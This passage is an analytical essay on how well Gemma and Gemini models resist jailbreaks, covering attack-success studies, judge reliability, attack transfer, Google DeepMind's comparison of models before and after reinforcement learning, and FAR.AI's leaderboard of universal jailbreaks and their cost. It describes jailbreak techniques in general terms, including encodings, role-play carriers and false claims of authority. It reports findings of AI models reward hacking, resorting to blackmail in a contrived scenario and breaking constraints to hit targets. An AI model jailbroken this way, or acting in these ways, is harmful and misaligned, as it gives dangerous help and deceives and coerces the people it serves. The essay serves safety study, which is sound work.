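Gemma 3 had the highest attack success rate with and without the search, and Gemma 4 had the lowest. Google's statement that Gemma 3's violations were "significantly low" can still be true, because Google used different prompts and counted violations of its own policies. But the results show that readers can't infer much from that statement about how the model behaves when someone is trying to break it.

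The standard deviation across seeds was 10.6 points for Gemma 2, 1.3 for Gemma 3 and 4.2 for Gemma 4, so the 2.3-point difference between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 is too small to mean much. Gemma 3's ASR was higher than Gemma 2's and Gemma 4's with every seed, but there were only three seeds. If Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 were equally robust, Gemma 3 would still do worse in all three runs one time in eight. In June, Mitra described the decline from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 as statistically significant, but he withdrew that claim in the revised study and called the result directional.

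The plain requests give better statistical evidence that Gemma 3 is weaker, because there are 400 of them. An ASR of 5.2% is about 21 successes, and 11.3% is about 45. If the requests were independent, chance would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time. But the gap suggests that Gemma 3 was more willing to answer openly harmful questions, which are the easiest kind of prompt for safety training to handle. That failure is weak evidence about how the model responds to new kinds of attack.

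More seeds would make the results for these four models more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the results hold for a whole generation. Gemma 3 also comes in sizes of 1 billion, 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, and any of them could be easier or harder to break than the one Mitra tested.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

The June version gave much higher rates: 59.4% for Gemma 1, 45.5% for Gemma 2, 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4. Mitra had counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The November version counts only answers with harmful content and estimates that the old method overstated the attack success rate by a factor of two to three.

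A model can fail to refuse without doing any harm. It may not manage to decode an encoded request and reply with nonsense. It may decode the text, treat it as a puzzle and stop there. If the attacker asks for a story about a chemist, it may write one that contains no usable chemistry. The relation between the two measures is

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

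The first version measured only the first factor on the right. The second factor, the share of answers that were harmful when the model didn't refuse, was about 49% for Gemma 3 and 36% for Gemma 4, based on the two sets of overall rates.

The two measures can give very different results, as they do for Gemma 4's answers about cybercrime. In the first version's count, attacks in this category succeeded 48.1% of the time on average, with rates for single seeds ranging from 2.8% to 91.7%. The corrected count lowered the average to 1.9%, which is consistent with two harmful answers in 108 cells (36 for each of three seeds). In one of the searches, Gemma 4 hardly ever refused these attacks but gave almost no harmful help.

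A developer may want to know about every failure to refuse, because the same request may later produce a harmful answer if the attacker rewords it or sends it to a more capable model. But non-refusals don't show how much harm a model does today, and they are especially misleading when the attacks garble the text. A weak model that can't read the request will look unsafe because it doesn't refuse, even though it doesn't understand enough to give a harmful answer.

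The four models rank in the same order by either measure, so the correction didn't overturn the finding about Gemma 3, though it did change the measured size of the problem. Summaries of the June version still circulate, and their figure of 68.7% for Gemma 3 is a non-refusal rate, which isn't comparable to an attack success rate from any study that required a harmful answer.

### A weak judge

The corrected rates still depend on an 8-billion-parameter judge. Mitra checked it by giving a sample of 52 answers to a larger model from the same family, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The two models' refusal labels matched in 96.2% of cases, but only 74% of the smaller model's harm labels matched the larger one's, with a Cohen's kappa of just 0.15.

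Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random but in the same proportions as now. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. As an invented example, suppose the small judge calls 90 of 100 answers harmful and the other 10 harmless. The large judge agrees on 68 of the 90 and 5 of the 10. They agree on 73 answers in total, but random verdicts would have matched on about 68, so kappa is 0.15.

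As the example shows, kappa can be low partly because one judge rated nearly all the answers in the sample harmful, so a kappa of 0.15 doesn't prove that the small judge was guessing. Still, if about a quarter of its harmful verdicts are wrong, the rates are too high. Multiplying each rate by 0.74 would give 24.9% for Gemma 3 and 9.1% for Gemma 4 and wouldn't change the order of the four models.

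The ranking would be less reliable if the judge made more mistakes on some models or topics than on others, and there is some sign that it did. The small judge rated all the copyright answers in the sample harmful, while the large judge rated half of them harmful. The sample of 52 answers is too small to establish an error rate for each category, let alone for each category in each generation.

The search also makes the judge's mistakes more common, because it keeps whichever attack scores highest, and a harmless answer misjudged as harmful scores as well as a real success. These mistakes will build up in the grid over 10,000 attempts. They would distort the results most for a robust model, which has few real successes. If mistakes filled 5% of the cells for every model, they would make up about a seventh of Gemma 3's apparent successes and two fifths of Gemma 4's.

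### Old attacks on new models

The part of the study that bears most directly on generalization is the replay. Mitra took the attacks found on one generation and sent them, unchanged, to the other three. If *A*ᵢ is the set of attacks in the grid for generation *i* and *M*ⱼ is the model of generation *j*, the transfer rate is

$$T_{ij}=\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{a\in A_i}\mathbf{1}\{M_j \text{ gives a harmful answer to } a\}$$

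When *i* and *j* are the same, this is the ASR after the search. When they differ, it measures how well attacks tuned to one model work on another.

In the first version, which counted non-refusals, attacks from other generations transferred to Gemma 3 about 45% of the time and to Gemma 4 only 14% to 18% of the time. Mitra took this as a sign that Gemma 4's safety gains generalize beyond the attacks that worked on earlier models. When only harmful answers are counted, all the transfer rates between generations fall to between 1.4% and 7.9%. The rates for Gemma 4 are still the lowest, at 1.4% to 2.8%, but the gap is much smaller in absolute terms. In the revised version, Mitra calls this weaker evidence that the gains generalize.

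Even that may be too generous. If Gemma 4's training had made it robust to attacks in general while the older models stayed vulnerable, old attacks would fail on Gemma 4 but often work on the other older models. In fact, they rarely worked on any model except the one they had evolved against. The highest transfer rate, 7.9%, is below the lowest ASR that any search reached against its own target, 12.3%. The simplest explanation is that most of these attacks exploit quirks of a particular model, so they fail on almost any other model, including one with no better safety training.

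The results for plain requests support the same conclusion. Requests with no disguise succeeded 4.6% of the time against Gemma 4, more often than attacks transferred from older models. Against Gemma 3, plain requests succeeded 11.3% of the time, and no set of transferred attacks can have succeeded more than 7.9% of the time. The disguises that the search evolved on other models therefore seem to have made the attacks less effective on these two. The comparison is rough, because the grid has the same number of cells for every category of harm and the 400 requests may not be evenly spread across categories. But a model doesn't need to resist a disguise that makes a request less effective, so a low transfer rate is a weak test.

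The transfer rates may also understate how often working attacks carried over, because Mitra replayed the whole grid, including cells where the search never found a working attack. Only 19.0% of the attacks in Gemma 2's grid worked on Gemma 2 itself, so a transfer rate of a few percent from that grid could mean that a fair share of the working attacks also worked on the other model. A better measure would be the share of successful attacks that also succeed on another model. Gray Swan measured transfer this way after its contest on hidden instructions, and found much higher rates for attacks that had succeeded against the most robust model. Those attacks came from people, who may rely less on one model's quirks than an automated search does.

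The search against Gemma 4 itself is the more demanding test because the attacks could adapt to the model. Their success rate was 12.3%, between four and nine times the rates for attacks transferred from other models. As with Google's defenses against hidden instructions, testing with a fixed set of attacks made the model look safer than it was against an attacker who adapted to it.

However, the search raised Gemma 4's ASR less than any other model's, both in points and by factor (2.7, compared with 3.0 to 4.1 for the others). If Gemma 4 had only learned to refuse plainly worded requests, disguising them should have helped the attacker at least as much as it did with earlier models. It helped less, which suggests that some of Gemma 4's resistance extends to disguised requests.

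Those disguises may not have been new to Gemma 4. HarmBench has been public since 2024, and the strategies and encodings in the grid are well known. Google doesn't publish the adversarial prompts it used to train Gemma, and it could easily have included all of these types. In the four-number comparison from the first section, Gemma 4's 12.3% could belong under *S*, for familiar attack types, or *U*, for unseen ones, and is probably a mixture of both.

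### Misinformation in Gemma 4

The success rate of attacks on Gemma 4 varied widely by topic. In the corrected results, attacks on cybercrime succeeded 1.9% of the time and attacks on misinformation 52.8%. Cybercrime had been the weakest category for the first three generations, so Google evidently fixed most of that problem. If the seven categories are about equally represented in the grid, misinformation accounts for about three fifths of the successful attacks on Gemma 4, and the average ASR in the other six categories is between 5% and 6%.

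Google may never have tried to train Gemma 4 to refuse these requests, so the training didn't necessarily fail to generalize from one kind of harm to another. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists policies on child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Help with cybercrime would usually count as dangerous content, because it could cause harm in the real world. Misinformation isn't on the list. Google mentions it separately as a general risk of language models, and responds with technical limitations, education and guidelines for developers.

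If Google didn't train Gemma 4 to refuse to write persuasive false articles, then HarmBench's standard for what the model should refuse differs from Google's, and many of the 52.8% aren't jailbreaks. They may still be harmful, but they aren't evidence about whether refusal training holds up under attack.

The same disagreement could explain part of Gemma 3's poor result. Gemma 2 didn't refuse 28.7% of misinformation attacks, and for Gemma 3 the share rose to 99.1%. Such a sharp change in one category looks more like a change in what the model will write than a general loss of resistance to attacks. Google made a similar tradeoff with Gemini 2.5 Flash around the same time. It trained the model to refuse less, and violations rose. A test limited to topics that Google's policies cover would show how much of the decline remains.

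### Many changes at once

Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 became less safe because it was the first of the four tested models to accept images, and the architectural changes this required may have disturbed its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best, so image input can't be the whole explanation. Mitra names other possibilities that the results don't rule out: a different mix of training data, a different recipe for learning from human preferences, or greater capability, which makes more attacks possible. For example, a harmful request in encoded text only works on a model that can read the encoding.

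According to its reports, Google also introduced the new approach to distillation, RL rewards for code and math, and much more training data in other languages between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Gemma 4 kept a similar post-training approach, yet its ASR was about a third of Gemma 3's. The Gemma 4 model tested was also larger, with 31 billion parameters compared with 12 billion for Gemma 3. If larger models are better at recognizing disguised requests, size alone could account for some of the improvement.

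Gemma 3 did worst of the four generations, even though Google described its new RL stage as a source of broad gains and harmlessness was among the stage's aims. This result doesn't fit the simple view that more RL makes models more robust. But it isn't evidence against RL, because Google changed too much at once, and Gemma 3 might have done even worse without the new stage.

Outsiders could remove some of these confounds using Google's released models. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 both come in a 12-billion-parameter version, and their largest versions are close in size, at 27 billion and 31 billion parameters. Running the same search on those pairs would show whether Gemma 4 keeps its advantage when the models are nearly the same size. Gemma 3's smallest model doesn't accept images, so comparing it with the next size up would give a rough idea of the effect of image input. Each search takes about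 four hours, so these tests wouldn't take long.

Separating the effects of RL and imitation is harder. A research group could apply SFT and then RL to one of Google's pretrained Gemma models and attack the model after each stage, but that would test the group's recipe instead of Google's. Testing Google's recipe requires comparing the SFT-only model with the production model, as Google DeepMind's researchers have done for Gemini.

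## Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team compared Gemini before and after RL, which outsiders can't do, and published the result in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. Josh Engels posted this short, informal update on two AI safety forums by mid-June 2026. Contrary to its expectations, the team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as RL.

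The team ran the comparison to learn which stage of training to work on, not to measure how well Gemini resists attack. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the update under "Deep Alignment", research into methods for aligning current Gemini models that should also work on future ones, and that aim explains much about the choice of tests.

### Two versions of each model

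The team ran SFT on pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash using the Gemini mixture, Google's own SFT data, then gave these SFT-only models and the production models the same tests. The two versions of each model share a pretrained network, so a difference in their scores can't come from architecture or pretraining data. The comparisons in Google's model cards don't control for these factors.

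The production models have also been through all of Google's training after SFT, including RL, which trains helpfulness and reasoning as well as safety. The comparison measures the combined effect of this training, so it can't isolate the effect of the safety rewards.

In the comments on the Google DeepMind update, one reader asked whether the team had used the same data and settings as the production run. The update names the data mixture but doesn't describe the settings. If the settings differed, the SFT-only models aren't quite the models Google went on to train with RL. Another reader asked what the team counted as SFT. The term could cover every stage that trains a model to imitate text, including training it to behave without instructions as it previously did with them. A broader definition would make it less surprising that SFT accounts for most of the behavior.

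### The tests

| Test | What the model gets | What the grader counts |
|---|---|---|
| ODCV | A task with tools and strong pressure to perform | Breaking a constraint to reach the goal |
| Alignment dilemmas | One prompt that poses a dilemma | "Wrong" decisions |
| Evaluation awareness | The same dilemmas | Signs that the model knows it is in a test |
| Unsafe answers | Harmful prompts | Unsafe responses |
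| Over-refusal | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Refusals |
| Reward hacking | A coding problem with a locked timing script | Cheating |
| User prompts | 50,000 random prompts from Google's AI Studio | Various unwanted behaviors in the model's reasoning and answers |

The ODCV (outcome-driven constraint violations) benchmark, developed outside Google, tests whether an agent will break a rule that keeps it from reaching its target. For example, an agent might falsify a safety record to meet a delivery quota.

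For the dilemmas, the team adapted Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one model normally probes another over a long conversation. The team cut each test to a single prompt, so the model faced no pushback after its first answer.

The coding test ran in an isolated environment inside Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The model had to make a program faster, as measured by a script it couldn't edit. A grading model judged how often Gemini engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task.

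The user prompts came from the free tier of AI Studio, a site where developers try out Gemini. Google had anonymized them and removed personal information. The team warns that many of the answers flagged in this test are probably false positives.

### Similar scores before and after

Google DeepMind published the scores as a bar chart with 95% confidence intervals but did not give exact scores in the text. It describes the SFT-only and production models as "remarkably similar" across the tests. It says it doesn't want to overstate the finding for other model families, and that the result may change in future versions of Gemini. It concludes that SFT is a good place to intervene and plans to intervene there.

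The reward-hacking result is the most surprising, because RL rewards a model for passing checks and so is the obvious stage for it to learn to cheat them. If the SFT-only models cheated about as often as the production models, the behavior arose before RL, from pretraining or the SFT examples.

The scores may be similar because two effects of RL cancelled out. RL on coding and mathematics might weaken refusals while the safety rewards restore them. To find out, the team would have to repeat the RL stage without the safety rewards. If the model then gave more unsafe answers, the safety rewards had been preventing them, which this comparison can't show.

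A real effect can also be hard to detect when unsafe answers are rare. On a test of 500 harmful prompts, for example, a fall from 5% to 3% could be due to chance.

The team doesn't describe any of its tests as a jailbreak test, which is the biggest gap for the question of generalization. The harmful prompts may have been plain requests, which SFT handles best. The four numbers in the comparison don't directly measure how the model handles unseen attacks, either before or after RL. Two models could refuse the same plain requests and still differ greatly when someone disguises those requests.

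The 50,000 user prompts probably include some real jailbreaks, but too few for the overall results to show whether RL made jailbreaks less successful. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, there would be 50. If RL halved their success rate from 40% to 20%, the number of successful jailbreaks would fall from 20 to 10, a change of 0.02 percentage points in the whole set. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of the answers would produce about 500 false positives, and chance variation in that number would easily hide a change of 10.

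The Google DeepMind team had already written in its previous update, *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, that comparing two models on a static set of prompts may miss important differences, especially rare ones. It built an agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and looks for consistent differences. The agent reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused policy-violating requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied.

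The team suggests using such agents to study the full effect of an SFT dataset or an RL environment. The SFT-only and production Geminis would be natural models to compare. But an agent might miss differences that appear only under a particular jailbreak. In one trial, the team made a model switch to British spelling only when a prompt contained spelling errors. None of the agent's 50 starting prompts contained any, and in the team's published example, the agent missed the change.

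A more direct experiment would run Google's automated red teaming separately against the SFT-only and production versions. This would show whether RL makes adaptive attacks harder, though not whether it helps against unseen kinds of attack. Google already has the attackers, the judges and all four models.

### Pretraining, SFT and the model that wrote the examples

The update's title credits SFT, but the finding is about the combined effect of pretraining and SFT. A reader asked how much each contributed. The team's comparison can't answer this because it covered only the SFT-only and production versions, not the pretrained models before SFT. SFT probably contributed most to refusals, because a pretrained network doesn't reliably refuse anything. Its contribution is less obvious for a tendency to cheat or break constraints.

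The team's next update, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published on 14 June, has some evidence on this. It examines three traits of SFT-only Gemini:

- Date confusion is Gemini's reluctance to believe that the year is 2026. The team measured it on 800 requests to summarize documents from that year.
- Blackmail is what Gemini sometimes resorts to in a highly contrived workplace scenario.
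- Negative emotion is the distress that Gemini expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The team trained copies of pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts and changed only the answers that each copy learned to imitate. The prompts came from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data of Olmo 3, an open model from another developer. Flash showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on the dataset's original answers, which two other companies' models had written. The team also tried answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and Flash's scores tended to move in the same direction as those of the model that wrote the answers.

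For these two traits, then, the SFT answers matter more than the pretrained network. Changing the teacher had little effect on negative emotion, but changing the prompts reduced it. Pretraining also seemed to play a part, since Olmo's pretrained model expressed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data. The relative influence of pretraining and SFT data evidently varies by trait, and the team didn't run this experiment on refusals of harmful requests.

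The result also makes it harder to conclude that RL contributes little. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the teacher in the experiment, is a production model trained with RL. If a similar model also wrote the examples in Google's SFT mixture, the SFT-only models could have picked up the effects of RL from those examples.

Google DeepMind doesn't specify which model wrote the mixture, but it attributes date confusion and blackmail largely to "the SFT teacher model". Google has also disclosed that other reasoning models wrote the example reasoning used in SFT for Gemini 3 Pro, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro is based. Developers usually train reasoning models with RL, so RL probably had some influence through the data, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

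The experiment doesn't prove that safety learned through RL passes to a student in this way. The traits it tracked were already present in SFT-only Gemini, so the teacher may have acquired them before RL. But the team concludes that a behavior is easier to pass on once a teacher has it, for example through RL. RL could add little to each new model and still be the original source of habits that models pass down through SFT. Repeating the comparison with SFT answers written by people, or by a model that has never been through RL, would test this.

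### Why removing bad examples didn't work

The team found that when SFT causes a bad habit, deleting the examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Date confusion disappeared when the team used Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest, but it remained when the team dropped the prompts altogether. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts on which either model role-played.

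The team isn't sure why the habit persists. Milder versions of it may remain in the examples that were kept, or the model may infer from those examples what sort of assistant it is supposed to be and adopt other behavior that fits. In both cases the model learns more from the examples than any single example shows, and the remedy is to replace the bad answers with good ones.

Training on refusals can also pass on unexpected traits. The team identified 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, that either Gemini or Olmo refused. Training Flash on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to everything else increased blackmail, even though the 89 answers made up less than 1% of the data. Flash apparently learned something other than caution from imitating a careful model's refusals, a form of generalization from SFT that a developer wouldn't want and couldn't easily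 predict.

### Is Google's safety RL just weak?

One reader of the Google DeepMind update commented that the company's post-training team may be "just bad at safety RL". The reader called Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, the classic case of poor safety training, and thought Gemini seemed more like Sydney than Claude or GPT models do. They also suggested that the adapted Petri tests might miss the properties that RL affects.

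The comparison with Sydney is weak. The commenter believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with RL, including some RL on refusals. Another reader cited the writer Gwern's speculation that Sydney had only SFT and that this explained its erratic behavior. If Gwern is right, Sydney shows what can happen without RL.

The main objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the experiment shows only what Google's reinforcement learning added to Google's supervised fine-tuning. A developer with better rewards or more varied safety prompts might get much more from reinforcement learning. The team's caution about other model families is consistent with that possibility.

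The pattern may extend beyond Google. According to Backlist, a site that collects links, the researcher Siva Reddy responded that the team had "rediscovered" year-old work showing that SFT matters more for alignment than RL from human feedback. If the pattern is broader, incompetence at one company would be a less likely explanation, although RL from human feedback is only part of what Google does after SFT.

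Even a well-designed RL stage may have little left to teach if SFT comes first and does its job. The reason lies in how RL updates a model, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* sets out in a simplified form. Geodesic is an AI safety nonprofit in Cambridge, England, that studies how a model's state before RL shapes what it learns during RL. In its toy model, each possible behavior *i* has a score θᵢ that determines how likely the model is to choose it, and RL changes the score in proportion to

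$$\pi_i\,(R_i-\bar{R})$$

πᵢ is the current probability of the behavior, *R*ᵢ is its reward, and *R̄* is the average reward over everything the model currently does. If a model already refuses nearly every harmful training prompt, refusing earns almost exactly the average reward, so the bracket is close to zero and RL barely changes the model. Safety RL then has much effect only if Google supplies prompts that the SFT-only model still gets wrong, such as harder jailbreaks.

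### Habits that the reward can't distinguish

The same formula suggests that RL may most strengthen whichever refusal habit SFT made most common, even when another would generalize better. Suppose a model facing a disguised harmful request refuses 30% of the time because it recognizes the wording, refuses 10% of the time because it recognizes the harm, and otherwise complies. A refusal earns 1 and compliance earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The update is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 for recognizing the wording and 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06 for recognizing the harm. RL therefore reinforces the more common habit three times as strongly, even though both earn the same reward.

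Geodesic proves that in its model, with small continuous updates, if two behaviors are equally rewarded, the one that started out more common keeps growing relative to the other. In practice, updates rely on a limited sample of answers, so luck in the early samples can also decide which behavior becomes dominant.

Its example of good and bad motives resembles the problem of unseen attacks. A model can succeed at its training tasks out of aligned or misaligned motives. Both produce identical behavior in training, so runs that start with different mixtures of the two have the same training curves. The runs differ only on unfamiliar tasks, where a model does well if the aligned motive was more common at the start. For refusals, this would mean that RL could cut the success rate of familiar jailbreaks almost to zero without making the model much better at recognizing harm in a new form.

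Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. The toy models are also built on the assumption that the reward can't separate the two habits. A developer can make the reward separate them by including harmful training prompts that lack the familiar wording, because a language model is rewarded on those only if it recognizes the harm. The variety of jailbreaks in the RL data may therefore matter more than the amount of RL.

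In the announcement of its research agenda, Geodesic Research argues that RL on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment. In one toy example, honest work solves 80% of tasks and cheating always earns the reward. A model that starts out honest first gets better at honest work, but with enough RL it ends up cheating. The similar reward-hacking scores for SFT-only and production Gemini could mean that Google's RL hadn't reached that point, so they offer little reassurance about a later Gemini with much more RL.

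### What imitation did on unfamiliar tests

The team followed its own advice and tried to improve Gemini through SFT. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how the team wrote a list of desirable traits and had Gemini 3.1 Pro produce conversations that displayed them. Pro's instructions listed the relevant traits, but the team removed those instructions before training Gemini 3 Flash on the conversations, so that Flash would learn to show the traits unprompted. The team also mixed in Flash's ordinary SFT data to preserve the model's other abilities.

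The training conversations each had a single exchange, mostly about difficult advice. The team chose safety tests that were meant to look different. In one, a red-teaming model played a therapy client and tried to get Flash to endorse the client's delusions. In another, an auditing model had five turns to make Flash violate a trait, and before each turn it decided whether to escalate, ease off or change its approach. The others were ODCV and a set of scenarios in which the model's goals or autonomy were threatened.

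SFT produced mild to significant improvements on all the alignment tests, while the model's capabilities stayed mostly flat. This is more direct evidence about generalization than the comparison with the production models, because the tests differ from the training data and in two of them an opponent applies sustained pressure. It suggests that imitation teaches more than the wording of its examples.

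The team used the auditing model to refine its method and recommends it for that purpose, so the final score on that test doesn't show how the method performs on a fully unseen problem. The tests also measure traits such as honesty under pressure, and a model that stops endorsing delusions could still comply with a disguised request for weapon instructions.

The team also compared SFT with BDPO, a form of preference training in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. BDPO was sometimes marginally better, but not consistently. The team found it harder to keep stable and decided it wasn't worth using over SFT. The two methods used similar data, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But BDPO, unlike RL, learns from answers written in advance, so the result doesn't show how RL would have performed.

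SFT also failed in the team's early attempt to teach Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every training example looked reasonable, but Flash learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples included too few cases in which asking was unnecessary. Safety training made only of harmful prompts and refusals would have the same flaw.

The dilemmas on which SFT-only and production Gemini looked alike each consisted of one prompt. After later work with the adaptive auditor, Google DeepMind wrote that some failures, such as a model changing its mind whenever the user pushes back, are almost invisible in a single exchange. The dilemmas were therefore poorly suited to detecting any effect of RL on how well Gemini holds its position under pressure.

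## Outside measurements of how often and how cheaply Gemini's safeguards break

Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini before and after RL didn't include a jailbreak test, but groups outside the company have attacked the production models with thousands of jailbreaks. These groups can't tell what RL added to SFT, but they publish absolute numbers, which Google's recent model cards don't include.

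FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, launched a ranking of AI companies' safeguards on 29 July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### 1,500 attacks from mostly public parts

The researchers built their attacks from 67 techniques. They adapted most of these from published papers, code repositories and online communities where people share jailbreaks, and developed a few themselves. Each attack puts the harmful request in one of 23 carriers, such as a role-play or an unfinished document, and combines it with a selection of the other 44 techniques. Of those, 21 add context such as a false claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages.

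The researchers tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer specified the other 500, favoring techniques that tend to work in practice but not tailoring them to any one model. The researchers used the same list for all four models and ran Gemini at its highest reasoning setting, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

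The researchers used only static attacks because a separate adaptive search against each model, for so many requests, would have cost too much. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. As with Google's tests of hidden instructions, results from fixed attacks are only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. The attacks were also short, with one message and sometimes a scripted follow-up, whereas Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks on Gemini 3 Pro had a success rate 55 points higher than single-turn ones.

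The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical requests for information that is harmful whatever reason the user gives. In the other half, the user openly states a harmful aim.

Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers screened the attacks first. They tried each attack on 8 requests per domain, then on 24 new ones, and dropped it from a domain whenever it worked on fewer than half. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 of the domain's requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

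A language model judged the answers, counting one as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist written for that request. This is much stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal, which inflated the first version of Mitra's results for Gemma.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
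|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

For Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain, meaning that they worked on most of the harmful requests in that domain (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 2.8%). The expert didn't adjust any attacks to Gemini, yet 46% of them were universal in at least one domain.

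Many of the 231 jailbreaks share techniques, so they represent fewer than 231 separate weaknesses. The expert also seems to have found no new kind of weakness. For Gemini and Grok, expert-guided attacks did best in nearly the same domains as random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already exposed.

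The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. The researchers compared the automated judge with human labels on 600 answers. For Gemini, the judge wrongly counted as successes 4.6% of the answers that people considered failed attacks, and missed 24.7% of those that people considered successful. A few false alarms can't raise a weak attack to the threshold of 54 successes out of 72, but missed successes can easily keep a strong attack below it. If the judge missed a quarter of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 68%.

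To count as a success, an answer had to be specific enough for an expert to check, but the researchers didn't test whether the instructions were correct or how much they would help someone build a weapon.

### What the $278 covers

The average cost is the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The random search against Gemini found 18 jailbreaks at an average of $278 each, for a total of about $5,000.

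An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who works through the attacks in random order. This attacker tries each one on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than 4, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. The number 103 comes from a power calculation. It is enough to accept an attack whose true success rate is 85% about four times in five, while accepting one whose true rate is only 75% no more than one time in twenty. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

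$$\text{cost}= c\times\big[\,8+s\,(103-8)\,\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times r$$

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt and *s* is the average chance that an attack survives the screening, so the bracket is the expected number of attempts per attack. *N* is the number of attacks in the pool and *W* is the number expected to pass both steps, so *N*/*W* is how many attacks the attacker goes through before finding one that passes. The factor *r* is at least 1 and grows when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas.

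Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs 3 cents, 10% of attacks pass the screening, 1% are universal, and *r* is 2. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the expected cost is $0.03 × 17.5 × 100 × 2, or $105.

This method puts the cost of a Gemini jailbreak between $307 and $581 in the four domains where the search succeeded. The estimate depends heavily on the attacker's efficiency. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay about $3,300 for a jailbreak in chemistry instead of $307. Gemini's median cost across the five domains ranged from $285 to $979 when the number of screening requests varied from 1 to 30. The ranking of the models stayed the same throughout, so it is more reliable than any dollar figure.

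The formula would divide by zero for models in which the researchers found no universal jailbreak, so they used the highest frequency of universal jailbreaks statistically compatible with finding none. The resulting $14,000 estimate therefore depends partly on how many attacks they tried. A larger test that also found none would have raised it.

The prices cover only what a developer charges for running the model through its API. They exclude the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which the attacker is assumed to have, and the cost of replacing accounts that Google shuts down. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the prices as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not of what anyone would pay for one. An attacker with expertise might pay less, since the expert's attacks were universal about 26 times as often as random ones.

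### Failures on known kinds of attack

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness found in its tests belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defenses against those attacks in production. Some of the working jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find with a search engine in about fifteen minutes. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards therefore did not require a new kind of attack.

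Google doesn't disclose which jailbreaks it trains on, so these results could belong under *S* or *U* in the four-number comparison, even though the techniques are public. Either Google trained on these techniques and the training didn't reliably stop them, or it left out attacks that anyone could look up. Neither case is a reason to expect good resistance to techniques that attackers keep private.

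Within each technique, the prompts may also have differed slightly from those Google trained on. Timm and colleagues expected widely shared prompts to fail if copied word for word, because developers patch them, so they usually kept the underlying mechanism and wrote a new version. If Google had trained on the original wordings, that training didn't carry over even to rewritten versions of the same attacks.

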